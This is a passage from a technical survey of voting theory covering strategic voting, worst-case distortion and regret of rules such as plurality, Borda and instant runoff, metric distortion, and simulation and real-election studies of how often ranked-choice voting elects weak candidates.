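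Lehtinen, who defended comparisons of utility in voting theory, has also argued that strategic voting can raise total utility. Voters are more likely to abandon a favourite when they care more about which of the other candidates wins, so strategic votes can reflect some of the strength of preference that an honest ranking leaves out.

*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) proves a result of this kind for iterative plurality voting. Everyone starts with an honest vote. Voters then take turns changing their votes, each choosing the change that gives them the best result they can get, until nobody wants to change again. In one of the paper's examples, nine voters split 3–3–3 among three options, and the tie-break picks option 1. After the changes, the winner is option 2 or option 3. If everyone's first choice is worth 1, their second 0.5 and their third 0, average utility rises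 from 0.39 to 0.50 or 0.61.

Kavner and Xia showed that iterative voting increases total utility on average when all rankings are equally likely. Nearly all of the gain comes from close races between two options, in which iterative voting chooses the one that would win head-to-head. However, the total gain stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, so the gain per person becomes tiny.

In the worst case, however, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. With three options and the utilities above, the loss can approach at least 0.17 per person. Their proof therefore rules out a general claim that strategic voting is harmful, but does not show that strategic voting is safe. They also cite earlier simulations, by Grandi and co-authors and by Tsang and Larson, in which welfare rose when voters had limited options for changing their votes or saw only their neighbours' votes.

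Quinn's simulations produced similar surprises. When he posted a chart of five rules in a thread titled *Simplified VSE graph*, one reader asked whether plurality really did substantially better than instant runoff if all voters were strategic. Another noted that approval voting did much worse with honest voters than with strategic ones, and suspected a fault in the model. There may be one, but the plurality result is plausible if the poll usually picks out two good candidates. Strategic voters then concentrate on those two and avoid vote splitting, the main weakness of honest plurality.

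The quality of voters' information may explain much of the disagreement. In *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, Emery and Wilson simulated voters who know very little about one another and vote to limit their own worst disappointment. They compared the results with honest voting and with the best possible outcome. They write that their findings support a growing belief that widespread strategic voting is good for society if and only if voters know enough about each other. Smith's strategic voters all trusted a poll that contained no information about the candidates' support, so his results show how much strategic voting can harm society when voters are badly informed.

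## Worst-case guarantees, 2006 to 2017

Whether Borda beat the Condorcet rules in simulated elections depended on how researchers drew the voters' utilities. Distortion, the worst-case ratio that Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006, needs no probability model, so a limit on a rule's distortion holds for every electorate. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues consider worst-case analysis the right approach when nothing is known about the voters' utilities, but call it the least practical of the three approaches they study.

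### Why each voter's utilities add up to 1

The worst case is meaningless unless something limits the utilities. Suppose 51 people value X at 0.001 and Y at 0, while 49 value Y at 1 and X at 0. Majority rule picks X, but the average utility of Y is about 960 times as high, and a number smaller than 0.001 would raise the ratio further. Choosing at random helps only a little. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* reports that, without some restriction on utilities, every rule's distortion grows at least in proportion to m, the number of options, and that picking an option at random without using the ballots already achieves about that distortion.

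The usual restriction is that each voter's utilities add up to 1. The 51 people must then value X at 0.5 or more, and the ratio cannot exceed 2.92. For majority rule between two options, the ratio can be at most 3, which is possible in an exact tie. With m options, the restriction means that a voter's favourite must be worth at least 1/m to them.

A drawback of this scale is that someone who would be delighted with any of five options and someone who would hate all five both count as valuing each option at 0.2. The regrets below use this scale, so they are not directly comparable with those in the original political assistant example.

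### Plurality's limit

Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, proved that plurality's distortion is at most m². The proof is short:

1. The n voters have n first places to give to m options, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them.
2. Each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², and its average at least 1/m².
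3. No option can have an average above 1, so the ratio is at most m².

The exact limit is a little over half of that. Suppose 100 voters split their first places equally among five options, and the tie-break picks W. W's 20 supporters value every option at 0.2. Another 20 voters value only B, at 1. The remaining 60 rank B second and value their favourite and B at 0.5 each. W averages 0.04 and B averages 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.54, which is 13.5 times as much.

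With m options, the same construction gives 1 + m²/2, and no election does worse under plurality. B's average cannot exceed W's by more than 0.5, because B cannot have more first places than W, and anyone who ranks B lower than first values it at 0.5 at most.

The distortion of any deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same option from the same ballots, grows at least in proportion to m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the proof with an election in which m − 2 options share the first places equally, and each of the other two options is second on half of the ballots. If the rule picks an option with no first places, every voter may value only their favourite, so the winner has zero utility. If it picks an option with some first places, the few voters who rank it first may value all options equally, while about half of all voters value the same second choice at 0.5. That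 second choice then has roughly m²/4 times the winner's total utility.

Runoffs have weaker guarantees than plurality because their winners can start with fewer first places. Here is an instant runoff with 100 voters, in which everyone who ranks P, Q or R first ranks W second:

| Option | First places | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | Removed first; W rises from 8 to 15 |
| Q | 12 | Removed second; W rises to 27 |
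| R | 24 | Removed third; W rises to 51 |
| S | 49 | Loses to W, 51 to 49 |
| W | 8 | Wins |

If W's eight supporters are indifferent and everyone else values only their favourite, W averages 0.016 and S, which plurality would have chosen, averages 0.506, about 32 times as much. Under instant runoff, each removal can at most double the eventual winner's votes, because the removed option has no more votes than the winner. With m options, the winner may therefore start with as little as 1/2^(m−1) of the first places, and the distortion is 1 + m·2^(m−2). The distortion of a two-round runoff is 1 + m(m − 1). With five options, the distortion is 41 for instant runoff, 21 for a two-round runoff and 13.5 for plurality.

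### Why Borda and Condorcet rules have no limit

The Borda count and the Copeland rule can choose an option that is nobody's favourite. Suppose three equal blocs of voters rank four options:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | A | Y | B | C |
| Bloc 2 | B | Y | C | A |
| Bloc 3 | C | Y | A | B |

With one voter from each bloc, Y earns 6 Borda points and A, B and C earn 4 each. Y also beats every other option head-to-head by two blocs to one, so it is the Condorcet winner and Copeland chooses it. If all voters value only their first choice, A, B and C each have an average utility of 1/3 and Y has an average of 0. The ratio is then infinite, and adding options or voters does not make it finite, but the regret is only 1/3.

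The same ballots also fit an electorate in which everyone values their top two options at 0.5 each. Y then averages 0.5 and the others 1/6, so choosing A would lose 1/3. Choosing A in this electorate has the same regret as choosing Y in the first, but the distortion is 3 for choosing A and infinite for choosing Y.

Distortion therefore favours plurality, which did badly in nearly all the simulations. Alipour and Goyal (2026) say in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such counterintuitive results have limited the framework's influence on the design of real voting systems, and show that the results change if voters' rankings contain random errors.

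### How random choice lowers distortion

In a tied vote between two options, the better one may have an average utility of 0.75 and the other 0.25. A rule that doesn't use chance may pick the worse option, making the ratio of the best average to the winner's average 3. A coin toss has an expected average of 0.5, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. Boutilier and colleagues showed that random choice helps much more when there are many options.

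The simpler of their two rules gives each option harmonic points, which are 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Half the time, the rule picks an option with probability proportional to its points. Otherwise, it gives every option an equal chance.

The points work because a voter who ranks an option k-th can value it at 1/k at most, since at least k − 1 other options are worth as much. An option's points are therefore never lower than its total utility. Let U be the best option's average utility and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m the points each voter gives out. The two halves of the rule give separate limits:

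- Picking by points chooses the best option with probability at least U/H. This contributes at least U²/(2H) to expected average utility, so the ratio is at most 2H/U.
- Picking with equal probability contributes 1/(2m), because the averages of all the options add up to 1. The ratio is therefore at most 2mU.

The first limit is tighter when U is large, and the second is tighter when U is small. They are equal when U = √(H/m), so the distortion is never more than 2√(mH). With 100 options, this bound is about 46, while plurality's distortion is 5,001.

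Boutilier and colleagues also proved that no rule can do better than the order of √m, and designed a more complicated rule that nearly reaches that bound. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* closed the remaining gap, according to Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*.

Caragiannis and Procaccia had the voters, rather than the rule, randomise. Their method was meant for cooperating software agents, such as a group of rovers on Mars, which can calculate utilities for a million possible plans but cannot easily transmit them. Each agent votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for that option. An option's expected number of votes is then its total utility, and plurality's distortion approaches 1 when there are many more voters than options. Designers can program rovers to vote this way, but people would have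 to know their utilities and be willing to sometimes vote for an option other than their favourite.

### Worst-case regret

Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2016), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, brought regret into this framework by looking for the utilities that maximise a rule's regret rather than its ratio. They were designing RoboVote, a website where people could vote on everyday matters such as which film to watch. They considered random choice practical when the lottery is run many times, or when voters are well informed or don't mind the outcome. RoboVote met none of these conditions, so they focused on deterministic rules.

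For one winner, the rule that minimises worst-case regret has a simple formula. Suppose the rule picks a when b would have been better. A voter who prefers b and ranks it k-th can lose at most 1/k, which happens if they value their top k options equally and the rest at 0. A voter who prefers a may be indifferent and gain nothing. The worst-case regret of a is therefore

regret(a) = max over b of (1/n) × [the sum of 1/(rank of b) over the voters who prefer b to a],

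and the rule picks the option for which this is smallest. If every voter who prefers b counted as 1 instead of 1/k, it would be the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

On the ballots from the political assistant example, Decline does worst against Take a position. The 35 people who rank Take a position first can lose up to 1 each, and the 25 who rank it second up to 0.5, for a worst-case regret of 0.475. The table also gives the worst-case ratio for each option on the same ballots:

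| Option chosen | Worst-case ratio | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 4.56 | 0.475 |
| Take a position | 4.86 | 0.45 |
| Both sides | 5.80 | 0.40 |

The two measures put the options in opposite orders. A rule that minimises the ratio picks Decline, as plurality does, while one that minimises regret picks Both sides, as Borda and Copeland do. Both sides has the worst ratio because only 25 people rank it first, so its average could be as low as 0.083, and dividing by so small a number gives a large ratio. In the election with three blocs, minimising regret picks Y, whose worst-case regret is 1/3, against 4/9 for each of the others.

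#### What the bounds establish

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the best deterministic rule has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.5 for any number of options. They also studied rules that select k winners from m options, assuming that a voter's utility for a set of winners is that of their favourite among them. The best worst-case regret is still 0.5 when k is at most half of m, and falls to 1 − k/m when k is larger. For randomised rules with a single winner, they showed that the best possible worst-case regret lies between 0.25 and ½(1 − 1/m²).

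Plurality also has a worst-case regret of 0.5, for the same reason that B's lead over W was limited. Both kinds of runoff have the same worst case. When instant runoff removes an option, the eventual winner has at least as many votes as that option, all from people who prefer the winner to it, so the same argument applies. A Condorcet winner also has a regret of at most 0.5, because fewer than half of the voters prefer any given rival and each of them can lose at most 1.

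| Rule | Distortion, 3 options | Distortion, 5 options | Worst-case regret, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-round runoff | 7 | 21 | 0.5 |
| Instant runoff | 7 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Borda count | No limit | No limit | 0.8 |

Borda is worse than the others by either measure. Suppose 79 of 100 voters rank B first and W second among five options, and 21 rank W first and B last. Borda elects W by 321 points to 316, while every other rule in the table would elect B. If the 79 value only B and the 21 are indifferent, Borda's regret is 0.79. With m options, its worst-case regret is 1 − 1/m.

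Plurality and the best deterministic rule have the same worst-case figure, 0.5, but this describes only the hardest sets of ballots, such as a simple tie between two options. The regret-minimising rule does as well as possible on every set of ballots, while plurality does much worse on some.

#### The experiments

Caragiannis and colleagues then tested how the rules perform on average. They compared the regret-minimising rule and the distortion-minimising rule with nine familiar ones, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and STV, which with one winner is instant runoff. Each simulated election had eight voters and ten options, since they expected small groups to use the website, and the rules had to select between one and four winners. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting with three kinds of data:

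- Utilities drawn at random from all those that add up to 1.
- Real ratings from the Jester collection, in which more than 50,000 people rated 150 jokes.
- Real rankings, such as 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, with utilities drawn at random to fit them.

Average regret was generally below 0.1, compared with a worst case of 0.5. To the researchers' surprise, the regret-minimising rule beat the distortion-minimising rule on average distortion as well as average regret. It also beat all nine familiar rules in every test except the selection of a single joke. Borda did well only when choosing a single winner, and plurality and STV only when choosing several.

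Because of these results, they found regret-based rules more compelling and put the regret-minimising rule on RoboVote. The distortion-minimising rule had no advantage in speed, since both rules are NP-hard when there are several winners, so no known method computes either quickly in every case. Their program for the regret rule picked three winners from 50 options in under ten seconds.

The researchers could not explain why minimising regret also gave lower distortion on average. One possible reason, suggested by the political assistant ballots, is that a rule that keeps the worst ratio down has to avoid any option that could have almost no utility, however unlikely that is, and so gives up broadly acceptable options. But the experiments don't show that this advantage would hold for a large public. They used only eight voters at a time, and the tests on sushi and similar rankings relied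 on invented utilities.

#### Adding one known average

The worst case is less severe when the rule can use information besides the ballots. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a vote between an existing policy, whose average utility is known, and an untried proposal. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. He finds that worst-case regret is smallest if the proposal is adopted only when its vote share exceeds the existing policy's average utility. A proposal with 35% support would therefore replace a policy that averages 0.3, but 75% support would not be enough to replace one that averages 0.8.

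The 51-to-49 vote between X and Y in the first section shows how much this can help. The same ballots could come from an electorate where X averages 0.306 and Y is better, or from one where X averages 0.755 and Y is worse. If X is the existing policy, Y's 49% is enough to replace it in the first electorate but not in the second, so Manski's rule chooses correctly both times. The rule can still be wrong in other cases, because the ballots and the known average never determine which policy is better. It also assumes that everyone votes, and votes sincerely.

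### Expected distortion and binomial voting

*Beyond the worst case* (2023) objects that distortion judges a rule by its worst election, however rare, and so may not explain why some rules work well in practice. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) keep the worst case over ballots but assume that all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. For each set of ballots, they calculate the expected ratio of the winner's total utility to the best option's. A ratio of 1 is perfect and lower ratios are worse, whereas higher values are worse in ordinary distortion.

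The motivating example is a city official who has to choose a voting rule and dislikes bad press. After an election, journalists can see the rankings but not the utilities. The official therefore wants a rule that, whatever the rankings, gives journalists no reason to expect a poor result.

With two options, majority rule is best by this standard for every distribution. With more, the points that maximise expected utility depend on the distribution. Gonczarowski and colleagues designed binomial voting for cases where nobody knows it. Its points are

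points for rank k = C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With five options, the ranks earn 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1. Divided by 2⁵ = 32, these are the chances that a voter's first, second, third, fourth and fifth choices are above the median of the distribution, since each utility has an even chance of being above it. The winner is thus the option that the largest number of voters can be expected to value above the median.

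If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, binomial voting obtains at least ν/2 of the expected utility of the best rule. For a median of 0.5 the guarantee is only a quarter, but it holds for any distribution with that median. With three options the points are 7, 4 and 1. These are evenly spaced, so binomial voting is the same as Borda and picks Both sides for the political assistant. In the election with three blocs it picks Y, the option that gave Borda infinite distortion.

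The assumption about utilities is strong. As in Weber's model, voters' tastes are independent and no option is expected to be better than another, which rules out political camps whose members share the same strong feelings. Boutilier and colleagues suggest avoiding such assumptions by fitting the points to a sample of people, if someone can measure their utilities. Finding the best points is computationally hard, but in their experiments the fitted points and Borda both had very low distortion on average.

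### Exact figures for two to five options

Most results on distortion describe how it grows as options are added, and ignore constant factors that matter when there are only a few options. Ebadian and colleagues worked out exact figures for up to five options. They proved that in the worst case, each voter always values their top r options at 1/r each and the rest at 0, where r can differ between voters. In the plurality example, r was 5 for W's supporters, 1 for B's and 2 for everyone else.

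The randomised rules in the next table pick an option with probability proportional to its points. The "Golden Rule" adds 1/m to each harmonic score. The plurality row comes from the formula 1 + m²/2.

| Rule | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any randomised rule | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Randomised harmonic | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
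| Golden Rule | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Randomised Borda | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Randomised plurality | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best deterministic points found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |
| Plurality | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

Among rules that choose each option with probability proportional to its points, the Golden Rule has the distortion that grows most slowly as options are added, so earlier theorists recommended it. But the plain harmonic rule has lower distortion with two to five options, and with three or more it beats every other common rule that Ebadian and colleagues tested. Borda's distortion has no upper limit when the highest score always wins, but it is close to the harmonic rule's when the points only set each option's probability of winning.

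Among deterministic rules based on points, plurality is the best found for two or three options, but not for four or five. With four options, giving 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 and 0 points to a voter's first to fourth choices lowers the distortion from plurality's 9 to 8.333. These points still favour first choices far more than Borda or binomial voting does, because in the worst case all of a voter's lower choices may be worthless to them.

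Ebadian and colleagues also give a method that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for a given set of ballots, so a group willing to use a lottery does not need a rule with fixed points. The method took less than a minute on 99% of the 7,742 sets of real rankings they tested.

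## Ranked choice against plurality in spatial models and real elections, 2015 to 2026

In the last section, instant runoff with five options had a worst-case distortion of 41, compared with 13.5 for plurality. Under metric distortion, which Anshelevich and co-authors proposed in 2015, instant runoff has a lower worst case than plurality.

### What distances rule out

Under metric distortion, voters rank the options from nearest to farthest, and their costs are distances. If d(i, x) is the distance from voter i to option x, then for a rule that chooses w,

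metric distortion = the largest possible value of Σ d(i, w) / min Σ d(i, x),

where the search runs over every arrangement of points that fits the ballots. Nobody has to rescale each voter's utilities to add up to 1, because all the distances come from the same space and so share a unit.

Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This limits how bad a winner can be. Suppose a share f of voters prefer the winner w to the best option b, and w and b are a distance D apart.

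1. Everyone who prefers w is at least D/2 from b. Anyone closer than that would be nearer to b than to w.
2. The average distance to b is therefore at least f × D/2.
3. Voters who prefer w are no farther from w than from b, and the others are at most D farther. The average distance to w is therefore at most (1 − f) × D more than the average distance to b.
4. Dividing the two gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2(1 − f)/f, which equals 2/f − 1.

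If at least half of the voters prefer option w to the best option, the ratio of w's total distance from the voters to the best option's is at most 3, a threshold that *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls critical. This bound applies to any Condorcet winner. A plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, where m is the number of options, so its ratio is at most 2m − 1. A Copeland winner may lose to the best option head-to-head, but it then beats or ties a third option that beats or ties the best one. Anshelevich and co-authors proved that a Copeland winner's ratio is never more than 5.

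| Rule | Metric distortion with m options |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Borda count | 2m − 1 |
| Instant runoff | Grows at least as fast as √(log m) and at most as fast as log m |
| Copeland rule | 5 |
| Best deterministic rule | 3 |

Piotr Skowron and Edith Elkind found the two limits for instant runoff. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) lists them alongside those for the other rules. The limits describe rates of growth and leave out constant factors, so they don't give an exact figure for, say, ten options, where plurality and Borda can reach 19.

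No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose one voter prefers a and another prefers b. If the rule picks a, the second voter may be at b and the first halfway between a and b, which makes the total distance to a three times the total distance to b. The same argument applies if the rule picks b.

In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves a distortion of 3, and a simpler one, Plurality Veto, followed. In Plurality Veto, each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they rank lowest among those that still have points, and the last option with a point wins. On the ballots from the political assistant example, "Both sides" wins whatever order the voters go in.

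### Why runoffs improve on plurality, and what they still lose

Instant runoff does better than plurality when several similar options split the vote. Suppose 100 people choose among ten answers on a line. Eight are near-identical balanced answers at 0, one is on the left at −2 and one is on the right at 2. Seventy-seven voters are at the centre and divide their first choices among the balanced answers. Another 11 are just over halfway to the left answer, and 12 are just over halfway to the right one.

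Each balanced answer gets 9 or 10 first-place votes, so the answer on the right wins under plurality with 12. Voters are on average 1.99 away from it, compared with 0.23 from a balanced answer, a ratio of 8.7. A two-round runoff does no better, because the second vote is between the answers on the left and right. With more balanced answers, fewer voters at the sides could produce the same result, so the worst case for a two-round runoff also grows at least in proportion to m. Instant runoff avoids this because the votes for an eliminated balanced answer pass to another balanced answer, and the last one left wins easily.

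Borda would also choose a balanced answer here, but it can choose the worse option when that option has near-duplicates. The last section described an election with five options in which Borda chose W although 79 of 100 voters ranked B first. If those 79 voters are at B, the other 21 are halfway between B and W, and the remaining three options are just beyond W, the average distance to W is 8.5 times the average distance to B, close to Borda's limit of 9 for five options. Instant runoff and plurality both choose B.

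Instant runoff can still eliminate a compromise before it receives any transferred votes. In one example, a compromise sits at the hub of a wheel, and five other options sit at the ends of spokes of length 1. Twenty voters are just past the midpoint of each spoke, so they all rank the option at their own end first and the hub second. The hub has no first-choice votes, so instant runoff eliminates it immediately. Measured along the spokes, voters' average distance is about 1.3 to any end option and 0.5 to the hub, and the ratio approaches 3 as spokes are added. Plurality also elects an end option, while Borda and Copeland elect the hub.

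Repeated removals can increase the loss. Skowron and Elkind track a group of voters who start near the best option. Each time instant runoff removes the option these voters support, their votes move to the nearest one left, and the distance covered by the end sets an upper limit on the distortion. In a star-shaped space like the wheel, many options can be near the same group of voters but far from each other, so the next choice may be much farther away. Fewer options can be arranged this way in a plane.

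Anagnostides and colleagues used this observation to show that instant runoff's distortion depends on the dimension of the space. They used the doubling dimension, which is the smallest d such that any ball can be covered by 2^d balls of half the radius. With m options, the distortion is at most of the order of d × log log m, and on a line it is at most a constant, however many options there are. They suspect that the log log m factor comes from their proof and that the true limit is proportional to d. A low dimension doesn't reduce the worst-case distortion of plurality or Borda, because their worst cases already occur on a line.

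### Noisy rankings and lotteries

In the worst cases above, voters who are halfway between two options all choose the same one. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, instead let voters rank with some randomness. In their main model, the probability that voter i ranks option A above option B is

d(i, B)^θ / [d(i, A)^θ + d(i, B)^θ],

where a larger θ means fewer errors. If θ is 2 and B is twice as far away as A, the voter ranks A higher with probability 0.8. Voters halfway between them split evenly.

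The next table gives the results for large electorates. "Random voter's favourite" means drawing one ballot and choosing its first option.

| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland rule | 5 | A constant, at most 2 when θ = 2 |
| Borda count | 2m − 1 | A constant if θ is at most 2, otherwise the order of m^(1 − 2/θ) |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Still proportional to m |
| Random voter's favourite | 3 | At least the order of m^(1/θ) |
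| Plurality Veto | 3 | At least the order of m^(1/(1 + θ)) |

Noise helps Copeland and Borda because they use every comparison on the ballot, and random errors tend to cancel out over many voters. It hurts rules that rely on the top or bottom of each ranking. A voter has only a small chance of putting any particular distant option first, but with many distant options these chances add up. Plurality Veto is the best deterministic rule when rankings are exact, but it loses that advantage under realistic error. Goyal and Sarmasarkar did not analyse instant runoff, which also depends on first places, so its distortion under noise is an open question.

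Choosing the winner by lottery lowers the worst case for exact rankings. In the two-voter example, a coin toss gives an expected total distance between voters and the winner of twice the optimum, instead of three times. Researchers once conjectured that some lottery could guarantee at most twice the optimum in every election, but Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that none can guarantee less than about 2.1126 times. The best known guarantee is 2.1441 times, from *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026), down from earlier records of 2.753 and 2.5.

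Shah's rule extends maximal lotteries. If we draw one option from a maximal lottery, the chance that a random voter prefers any given rival to it is at most 1/2. Other lotteries allow k draws, and the chance that the voter prefers the rival to all k options is at most 1/(k + 1). Shah made the number of draws random, choosing among 1, 2, 9 and 10. He obtained the proofs by guiding the language model GPT-5.6-Sol, and checked the results himself.

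Maximal lotteries guarantee a ratio of 3 using only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other option. Charikar and colleagues note that developers collect preferences in this pairwise form when they train language models. They proved that no deterministic rule using only these counts can guarantee a ratio of 3. The best ratio such a rule can guarantee is between 3.1128 and 3.9312.

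### Instant runoff with voters on a line

Worst-case ratios don't show which positions a rule tends to favour. Kiran Tomlinson, Johan Ugander and Jon Kleinberg studied that question for voters spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. They proved that if at least one option lies between 1/6 and 5/6, instant runoff always chooses an option in that range. Tomlinson outlines the proof in AIhub's *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting* (2024). With the numbers filled in, it goes as follows:

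1. Call options between 1/6 and 5/6 moderate and the rest extreme. Instant runoff removes one option at a time, so at some point only one moderate option is left.
2. If extreme options remain on both sides, the nearest two are more than 2/3 apart. The moderate option gets every vote from halfway to one neighbour to halfway to the other, which is more than 1/3 of the total.
3. At least two extreme options share the remaining votes, so one of them has less than 1/3. Instant runoff removes an extreme option next.
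4. Once extreme options remain on only one side, the moderate option has more than half the votes and wins.

Plurality has no such guarantee, because many moderate options can split the vote and let an extreme one win. An option on the far right can win even when 99% of the voters are on the far left, if enough options on the left split their votes.

Suppose a voter's utility is 1 minus their distance to the winner. Voters' average distance to an option at x is [x² + (1 − x)²]/2, which is 0.25 at the centre, 0.361 at 1/6 and 0.5 at either end of the line. If at least one option is moderate, instant runoff's regret is therefore at most 0.111. Plurality's regret can come close to 0.25.

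Instant runoff may still reject the central option. With options at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.69, the middle one gets only 19.5% of first choices and is eliminated first, and the option at 0.69 then wins with 50.5%. Plurality chooses the same option. The regret is small here, at 0.036. A Condorcet rule would choose 0.5, since on a line it always picks the option closest to the median voter.

The theorem extends to other symmetric distributions of voters, with a different range for each, but it fails if most voters are near the two ends. It also depends on the space having one dimension. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) defines an exclusion zone as a set of positions that always contains the winner if it contains at least one option. The paper proves that instant runoff has no exclusion zone except the whole space when voters are spread evenly over a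 rectangle or a higher-dimensional box.

The proof uses a chain of elections. In the first, an option that would beat every other position head-to-head loses. Each winner then loses the next election, until an option that would lose to every other position head-to-head wins. Any exclusion zone must contain the option that lost the first election. It must also contain every winner in the chain, because each one defeated an option already in the zone.

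Some irregular spaces with more dimensions do have smaller zones. Tomlinson and colleagues also examined 56 school friendship networks, in which pupils prefer candidates closer to them by friendship links. They found probable zones in 33, but these covered 95% of the pupils on average, so instant runoff ruled out only the few pupils outside them. The results for boxes show that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

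### How often instant runoff elects the least popular candidate

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, estimated how often instant runoff chooses badly among three candidates. It cannot elect a Condorcet loser, who would lose both head-to-head votes, or the candidate with the fewest first places. They therefore used four other definitions of the weakest candidate:

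- The Borda loser has the lowest Borda score.
- The Bucklin loser comes last under Bucklin voting, which counts first places and then adds second places if nobody has a majority.
- A third candidate may be the weakest by having the most last places.
- The candidate with the lowest total utility has the greatest total distance from the voters.

McCune and Wilson placed 4,001 voters and three candidates at random on a line or a plane and simulated 100,000 elections for each model. The voters formed either one central cluster or two camps centred at −1 and 1, which were equal in size or split 60 to 40. They also calculated exact or near-exact probabilities for two models without positions. One makes all rankings equally likely for each voter, and the other makes all possible vote totals equally likely.

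The next table shows how often instant runoff elected each kind of weakest candidate. The camps have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last column, each voter has a 35% chance of naming only one candidate, a rate based on American elections.

| Electorate | Lowest utility | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places | Lowest utility, with short ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, line | 0.19% | 1.74% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
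| Equal camps, line | 0.69% | 8.86% | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 60–40 camps, line | 3.68% | 1.68% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| One cluster, plane | 0.11% | 0.33% | 0.89% | 1.27% | 0.5% |
| Equal camps on both issues, plane | 2.70% | 12.08% | 2.15% | 8.53% | 21.2% |
| All rankings equally likely | – | 2.81% | 7.18% | 7.18% | – |
| All vote totals equally likely | – | 1.78% | 4.99% | 6.38% | – |

A candidate drawn at random would have the lowest utility in a third of elections, so instant runoff does much better than chance in nearly every row. The zeros occur because nobody ranks the middle candidate on a line last. The outer candidate with more last places is therefore ranked last by a majority and would lose both head-to-head votes. Most of the failures McCune and Wilson examined were center squeezes.

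The figure of 21.2% comes from a very polarised electorate with many short ballots. Vote splitting probably explains much of it. Suppose two camps have 50 voters each, and one camp divides 26 to 24 between two candidates. If 35% of the weaker candidate's ballots name nobody else, only about 16 of the 24 votes transfer when that candidate is eliminated. The other camp's only candidate then wins by 50 to 42, even if they are the farthest from the centre.

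These percentages measure how often instant runoff fails, not the size of the regret, which can be tiny in the most polarised electorates. If half the voters are at −1 and half at 1, every position between them has the same average distance from voters, because moving towards one camp means moving equally far from the other. The worst of three candidates between the camps may therefore have only negligibly lower utility than the other two.

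McCune and Wilson also compared instant runoff with plurality and a Condorcet rule in two-dimensional models of polarised electorates. Plurality was much more likely to elect the candidate with the lowest utility, which fits Smith's finding that it had higher regret with honest voters. The Condorcet rule was generally slightly better than instant runoff, and substantially better only when polarisation was severe. With short ballots, these two rules elected the lowest-utility candidate about equally often.

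#### The real elections

McCune and Wilson then examined 325 Australian elections, 1,128 Scottish ones and 401 American ones. Only 185 had three candidates, so they ran instant runoff on the others until three remained. Most of the Scottish elections had several winners, so they also analysed a version with one candidate per party to make these elections more comparable. That version appears below.

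For some tests, the researchers completed the ballots that named only one candidate. If 60% of the full ballots with A first put B second, they also put B second on 60% of the ballots that named only A.

| Dataset | Bucklin loser, original ballots | Borda loser, completed ballots | Most last places, completed ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | 1 (0.31%) | 19 (5.85%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 16 (1.42%) | 16 (1.42%) | 38 (3.37%) |
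| United States | 2 (0.50%) | 1 (0.25%) | 11 (2.74%) |

One of the two American cases is a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis. With three candidates left, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. After Gordon was eliminated, Worlobah beat Arab 4,056 to 4,037. Worlobah was the Bucklin loser, but the three also formed a cycle: Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab.

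The Borda loser in Minneapolis depends on how many points an unranked candidate gets. It is Worlobah if unranked candidates get no points, Gordon if they get half a point and Arab if they get one point. McCune and Wilson left utility out of this part of the study because calculating it requires the voters' positions, and ballots contain only rankings.

### What incomplete ballots change

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used the Cooperative Election Survey, a large academic survey of American political attitudes, to argue that Condorcet rules elect much more moderate winners than instant runoff. But a centrist usually needs second places from both sides, so ballots that omit second choices could remove much of this advantage. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) followed up the study in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, testing this possibility with data from the same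 survey.

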